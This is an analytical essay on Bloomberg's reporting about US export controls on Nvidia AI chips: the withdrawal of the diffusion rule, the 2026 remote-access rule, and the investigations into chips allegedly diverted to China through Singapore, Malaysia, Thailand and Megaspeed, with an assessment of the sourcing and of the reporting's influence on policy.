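Nvidia told Bloomberg for the January story that a "last-minute rule" covering most of the world would not reduce misuse and would threaten economic growth. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip companies' trade group, opposed making such a large change during a presidential transition. The leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China supported the rule. They had written to Raimondo the week before that demand for American AI was a chance to "pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit".

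On 13 January Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, published a blog post that called the rule "sweeping overreach" and praised Trump's first administration. Goldman described this as a marked change for a company that had mostly left politics to trade associations and spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022. Finkle also complained that officials had drafted the rule "in secret". Bloomberg had already reported the rule's main terms, and the idea of caps three months earlier, but these leaks didn't give companies the formal chance to comment that a proposed rule would have.

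Foreign governments had more to gain from bargaining than from public protest. The United Arab Emirates pressed for its own agreement and pledged to invest as much as $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years. Lai and Hawkins wrote that this "bent the conversation in the country's favor" in *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions*, the Bloomberg story of 7 May 2025 that revealed the plan to drop the rule. Oracle also had a direct interest, because its planned data centres in Malaysia would have exceeded the rule's limits.

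Axios reported the withdrawal on the same day as Bloomberg, citing its own source, in *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Axios reported that the administration would act on Thursday 8 May, while Bloomberg wrote more cautiously that an announcement could come as soon as that day. The announcement came on Tuesday 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to replace it.

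### The argument over the caps

The Biden administration argued that controls aimed only at China were too weak because Chinese companies could smuggle chips through other countries or rent computing power there. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would make both harder. Officials also wanted the most advanced AI training to stay in the US and allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites government assessments that advanced models could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance.

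Opponents thought the rule punished the wrong countries. The Trump administration complained that it reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status" and burdened companies with paperwork. Nvidia argued that countries with limited access to American chips would turn to China.

Nvidia's argument depends on China having chips to export, and Bloomberg had reported in October 2024 that officials disagreed about how soon that would happen. If Huawei could barely supply the Chinese market in 2025, as IFP's estimate of its output implied, countries under a cap had no good alternative to US chips, and the US could be strict for a few years without much risk. The complaint about friendly countries is harder to answer. Poland and Israel are not obvious routes for smuggling chips to China, and a rule aimed at diversion could have named the countries where officials suspected it.

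### Malaysia, Thailand and the rule that followed

One of Bloomberg's sources said in May 2025 that Trump's officials intended to impose curbs on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. The announcement of 13 May mentioned neither country. In July Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule for the two, but the department issued no such rule that year.

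According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. It also requires a licence for chips sent anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. By 26 November Nvidia had halted shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

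Bloomberg had therefore named two of the five countries eighteen months in advance, but it is less clear that its sources were describing the same policy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. The Commerce Department's 2025 draft may have supplied some of the text, or it may have been abandoned.

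### The trouble with unnamed officials

An official who wants to test an idea can leak it, watch the reaction and deny everything if the reaction is bad. The October 2024 report fits this pattern, because officials were still arguing and either camp could have gained from publicity. If somebody leaked the plan as a test, the reaction did not lead officials to scale it back. The January report looks less like a test, because it came out five days before the rule and the reported limits did not change.

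Leaks also move share prices. Nvidia fell more than 1.5% in early trading the day after the October report and more than 1% in late trading after the January one, and rose 3.1% after the report of the withdrawal. These moves are modest for a stock as volatile as Nvidia, and other news may account for part of them. In May, Bloomberg's habit of publishing the headline before the details hurt investors who bought on the headline alone. Newsquawk's *US President Trump to rescind global chip curbs amid AI restrictions debate* (2025), a bulletin for traders, recorded that US stock futures jumped at once, then gave back part of the gain because the details were less favourable than the headline.

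Investors would still have been on an unequal footing if Bloomberg had not published, because officials, lobbyists and some companies already knew about these plans. Publication at least narrowed their advantage, even if Bloomberg's paying subscribers benefited before everyone else.

Many drafts never take effect. Even the diffusion rule, which BIS published in full, never bound anyone. A report of a draft can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to what companies will have to do. Bloomberg described plans well and predicted their announcement to within a few days, but it could not know whether the plans would last.

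In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had received a subpoena in an antitrust investigation, which Nvidia denied. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers can compel a company to hand over documents with a civil investigative demand, which people often loosely call a subpoena. If that is what Nvidia received, its denial was literally correct and Bloomberg was right about the substance. Bloomberg should still have used the exact term, because investors may read "subpoena" as a sign that a case has become more serious.

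In Bloomberg's defence, its reporters told readers a good deal about the limits of what they knew. They explained why sources wanted anonymity, marked claims that came from only one person, and said when plans were unfinished. They also asked Nvidia and the agencies for comment, and printed Nvidia's objections at length. Readers who noticed the phrase "one of the people said" would have put less trust in the claim about model weights, which was too simple, and the claim about Malaysia and Thailand, which took eighteen months to come true.

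### Influence on the rule

There is little evidence that these reports changed policy. The limits published on 13 January were the ones Bloomberg had reported, so the January story did not lead officials to alter them. Nvidia and the trade group had their objections ready when Bloomberg called, and would presumably have made them the following week anyway. The withdrawal would have become public on the same day through Axios. Both the official announcement and Dille's account point to other causes for the November 2026 rule.

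The October 2024 report had the best chance of making a difference, because it gave companies and governments three months' notice of an idea that officials had not settled. Researchers, at least, are known to have used it. On 17 October, Friedland (2024) discussed it in the newsletter of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. BIS had expanded its programme for approving data centres in advance weeks before, and he saw the programme and the caps together as an attempt to keep profitable sales going without letting the chips reach China. The January rule combined the caps and the programme in this way.

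## Tracing chips suspected of reaching China

Export controls on Nvidia's chips achieve little if buyers can ship them on to China. From early 2025, Bloomberg looked for signs of such diversion, first in officials' statements, then in planning documents and customs records.

### DeepSeek and the Singapore servers

Early that year, Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Lutnick publicly suggested that DeepSeek had evaded the controls to build its R1 model. DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, say they acquired their A100s and H800s before Washington cut off access to each chip, according to Fortune (2025).

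The most specific allegation against DeepSeek came from another outlet, The Information, in December 2025. Its unnamed sources said smugglers installed Blackwell chips in data centres outside China, waited for the equipment to pass inspection, then dismantled it and shipped it to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised this account.

Nvidia's accounts made Singapore look more suspicious than it was. Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue to Singapore in the year to January 2025, ten times as much as two years earlier, but that figure covers sales invoiced there, even if the chips were shipped elsewhere. Nvidia put shipments to customers based in Singapore at about 2% of its revenue, and a Singaporean official put chips delivered to the country at under 1%. Neither figure shows where the rest of the chips invoiced there went.

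Singapore then opened its own case. Bloomberg's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) covers a briefing by the law minister, K Shanmugam, after local media reported arrests in the case. The suspects had allegedly misled Dell and Super Micro, two American server makers, about who would use servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam said the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. He said the police had acted on an anonymous tip, not at another country's request, and he did not link the case to DeepSeek.

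Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The alleged victims are the server suppliers, so a conviction would establish that the men lied about the end user, but not that the chips reached China.

### Plans for 115,000 chips

In July 2025 Bloomberg published an analysis of investment approvals, tenders and company filings from western China. It found that local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024, whose developers intended to install more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. About 70% of the capacity was planned for a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One developer, the energy company Nyocor, planned to install 625 eight-chip servers, or 5,000 chips, starting with 250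 servers.

An approval records what a developer wants to build, and a tender is a request for bids, so these documents don't show that any chips were delivered. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025 at least seven of the projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services. Developers also had a reason to exaggerate, because Xinjiang officials were offering investors a 20% discount on electricity.

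Even the capacity that officials described as finished is hard to interpret. The Xinjiang government said one data centre already provided 24,000 petaflops, which Tom's Hardware equates to about 12,000 H100s. That conversion holds only for 8-bit calculations. At 16 bits, the same total would take about 24,000 H100s. Huawei's chips could also provide that capacity.

Bloomberg asked people familiar with US smuggling investigations about the plans. They had not heard of the projects and doubted that any smuggling network could supply the more than 100,000 restricted chips required. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that all of China had about 25,000. Nvidia said that an online request for restricted chips was far from a working data centre, and that it provided no support or repairs for such products. The company has an interest in playing down smuggling, but its argument is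 reasonable for a cluster of 80,000 chips, which would normally need the manufacturer's engineers, though weaker for a few hundred.

Bloomberg reported all these doubts, but others sometimes repeated the number without them. In its headline, RCR Wireless presented dozens of separate plans as something that "China aims to deploy". Finding H200s at the sites today also wouldn't be enough to show an export violation, because BIS has since licensed some for China.

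### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inspections

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. It rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Alibaba is one of its customers. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Megaspeed would have broken the rules if it had sent chips to China without a licence, or if it was in practice a Chinese company, which would have needed licences to buy the chips.

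*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, October 2025) was the first to report a US inquiry. The paper's reporters visited sites in four countries, interviewed more than 30 people and found records of over 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia products, worth nearly $2 billion, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Most came from the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. A BIS official had visited a Megaspeed data centre in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. That worried investigators because a company can show boxed equipment to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. They suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

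In December 2025, Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's import records with Nvidia's own inspections. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half of them, at least 68,000, were Blackwells. But Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that US officials had received. These figures come from MEXC's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's story. According to another summary, Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

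A gap of this kind has several possible explanations besides smuggling:

- **Storage.** Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the diffusion rule. A buyer that rushes to beat a deadline may not have enough powered buildings for what it has bought.
- **Timing.** The customs total runs to November 2025 and includes a batch of Blackwells from that month. Nvidia's staff can't have seen chips that arrived after their visits.
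- **Counting.** A customs record gives the importer, the supplier, a product description and a value. One from June 2024, for example, describes $25.4 million of servers with H800s. Analysts have to work out the number of chips from such descriptions, and can misread them.
- **Legal resale.** Megaspeed could have sold or moved chips to a country where they needed no licence.

The best of these explanations is storage, which Nvidia itself offered. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. In mid-November 2025 it had told Bloomberg that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. Megaspeed said that it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls,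 and that Bloomberg's article could mislead readers.

Nvidia also said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. This matches the company's registration, which names a Singaporean businessman as the owner. But Singapore's government later said that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who had transferred all her shares by November 2023, had been Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and "one of its key controllers", according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

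### The GB300 shipment

Nvidia's account became harder to accept in November 2026. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. Hawkins reported for Bloomberg that Malaysian trade records showed Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell chip, in November 2025. They were worth about $787 million, or $45,000 each, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. These chips are almost certainly the late batch in Bloomberg's December story, so the news was mainly that the shipment conflicted with the ban.

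The ban and the shipment could both be real. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, so a partner might have supplied Megaspeed anyway. Old stock is a less likely explanation, because the first GB300 systems reached customers in July 2025, after the ban. The shipment also doesn't look like spare parts, since it contained $787 million of new chips. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. This is odd because, by Nvidia's later account, it had already cut Megaspeed off five months earlier.

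The same investigation raised doubts about Nvidia's inspections. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count, given to US officials, of the chips its partners sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. Nvidia had also told them that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of the operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on those two. These findings may matter more than the original gap, because the inspections were the main evidence that the chips had not been moved.

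On 28 November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Chinese financing records describe a rack of GB300s as security for a $14 million loan and list another Blackwell server at the same site. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). This is much better evidence of chips in China than a gap in an inventory, but a rack holds only 72 chips, so it cannot account for tens of thousands.

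National trade statistics suggest diversion on a larger scale. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers who lie to Malaysian customs but declare the goods on arrival would produce this gap. Ordinary bookkeeping would also produce part of it, since importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. The data doesn't identify Megaspeed or any other company.

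### The criminal investigations

BIS had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the bureau's agents in August 2025. The New York Times reported that he cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of chip controls. The agents declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to follow standard procedure. Some officials still feared that the contact could taint the case. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to pause its investigation and is now running a criminal inquiry.

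Singapore began its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025 and concluded that it had too little evidence of a crime by Alice Huang. After the November 2026 reports, Malaysia started checking whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Megaspeed said the media claims lacked "verifiable evidence". It also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm publishes the count, outsiders could compare it with the customs records.

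Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that US officials were investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore. The following month, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a separate case, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Singapore's government said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and had been sent to Malaysia, but it did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

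In a separate case in 2026, US prosecutors alleged that Super Micro's co-founder had worked with brokers and an unnamed South-East Asian company, "Company-1", to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. In May, Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI programme. It reported that the servers were worth billions of dollars and that Alibaba was one of several end customers. The identification of the Thai company and the claim about Alibaba come from people familiar with the matter, so they are harder for readers to check than the prosecutors' allegations, which are public and can be tested in court.

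Bloomberg was also first to report, at the start of December 2026, that prosecutors had sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about both Megaspeed and the Super Micro servers. Reuters confirmed the subpoenas through its own source, who said prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) also cited its own sources. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said Nvidia was "not a target of an investigation". Super Micro said Megaspeed had never been its customer, so the two cases may be largely unrelated. Nvidia said it cooperates with all government requests and did not dispute the word "subpoena", which it had disputed in 2024.

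### Influence on researchers, Congress and the remote-access rule

The clearest use of Bloomberg's work is by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. The summary of C4ADS (2026), published in September, credits Bloomberg and The New York Times with identifying Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, and repeats the $4.6 billion figure. C4ADS adds its own research into who owns the company. The New York Times had already used C4ADS's analysis of Megaspeed's connections in October 2025, so C4ADS did not learn about the company from Bloomberg.

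In other records, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.3% of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the records explicitly mention.

The case that Bloomberg influenced the remote-access rule of November 2026 is weaker. The rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers, equal to only about 330 of Nvidia's B200s. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule therefore covers large rentals like those Megaspeed offered to Alibaba, even if every chip stays in Malaysia.

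The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by the growth of cloud computing and cited no news reports. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years", but he didn't cite any reporting either (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* revealed that the rule was nearly ready, and its headline suggests that people had expected it for some time. The scandal may have sped up the rule. If so, The New York Times deserves at least as much credit as Bloomberg, because it disclosed both the Megaspeed inquiry and the suspicions about Alice Huang.

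Members of Congress proposed tracking chips even earlier. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, before Bloomberg's Xinjiang analysis and before anyone had reported on the Megaspeed inquiry. The DeepSeek and Singapore stories came early enough to have influenced the bill, but both concerned government investigations that members could have heard about without Bloomberg.

The bill would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips themselves. A signal's travel time limits how far away a chip can be, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres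 away. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is far away, since networks cause delays, and a chip in a box can't respond at all. Somebody would still have had to inspect the boxes of equipment that BIS found in Malaysia.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. MIT Technology Review published his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips because it lacks proper records of its own, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

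In November Congress was considering three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, including one that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) attributes the new momentum to the scandal as a whole. That scandal includes Bloomberg's reporting on the missing chips, the resignation, the suspicions of spying and Nvidia's contacts with the Commerce Department, and nobody has shown which of these changed votes.
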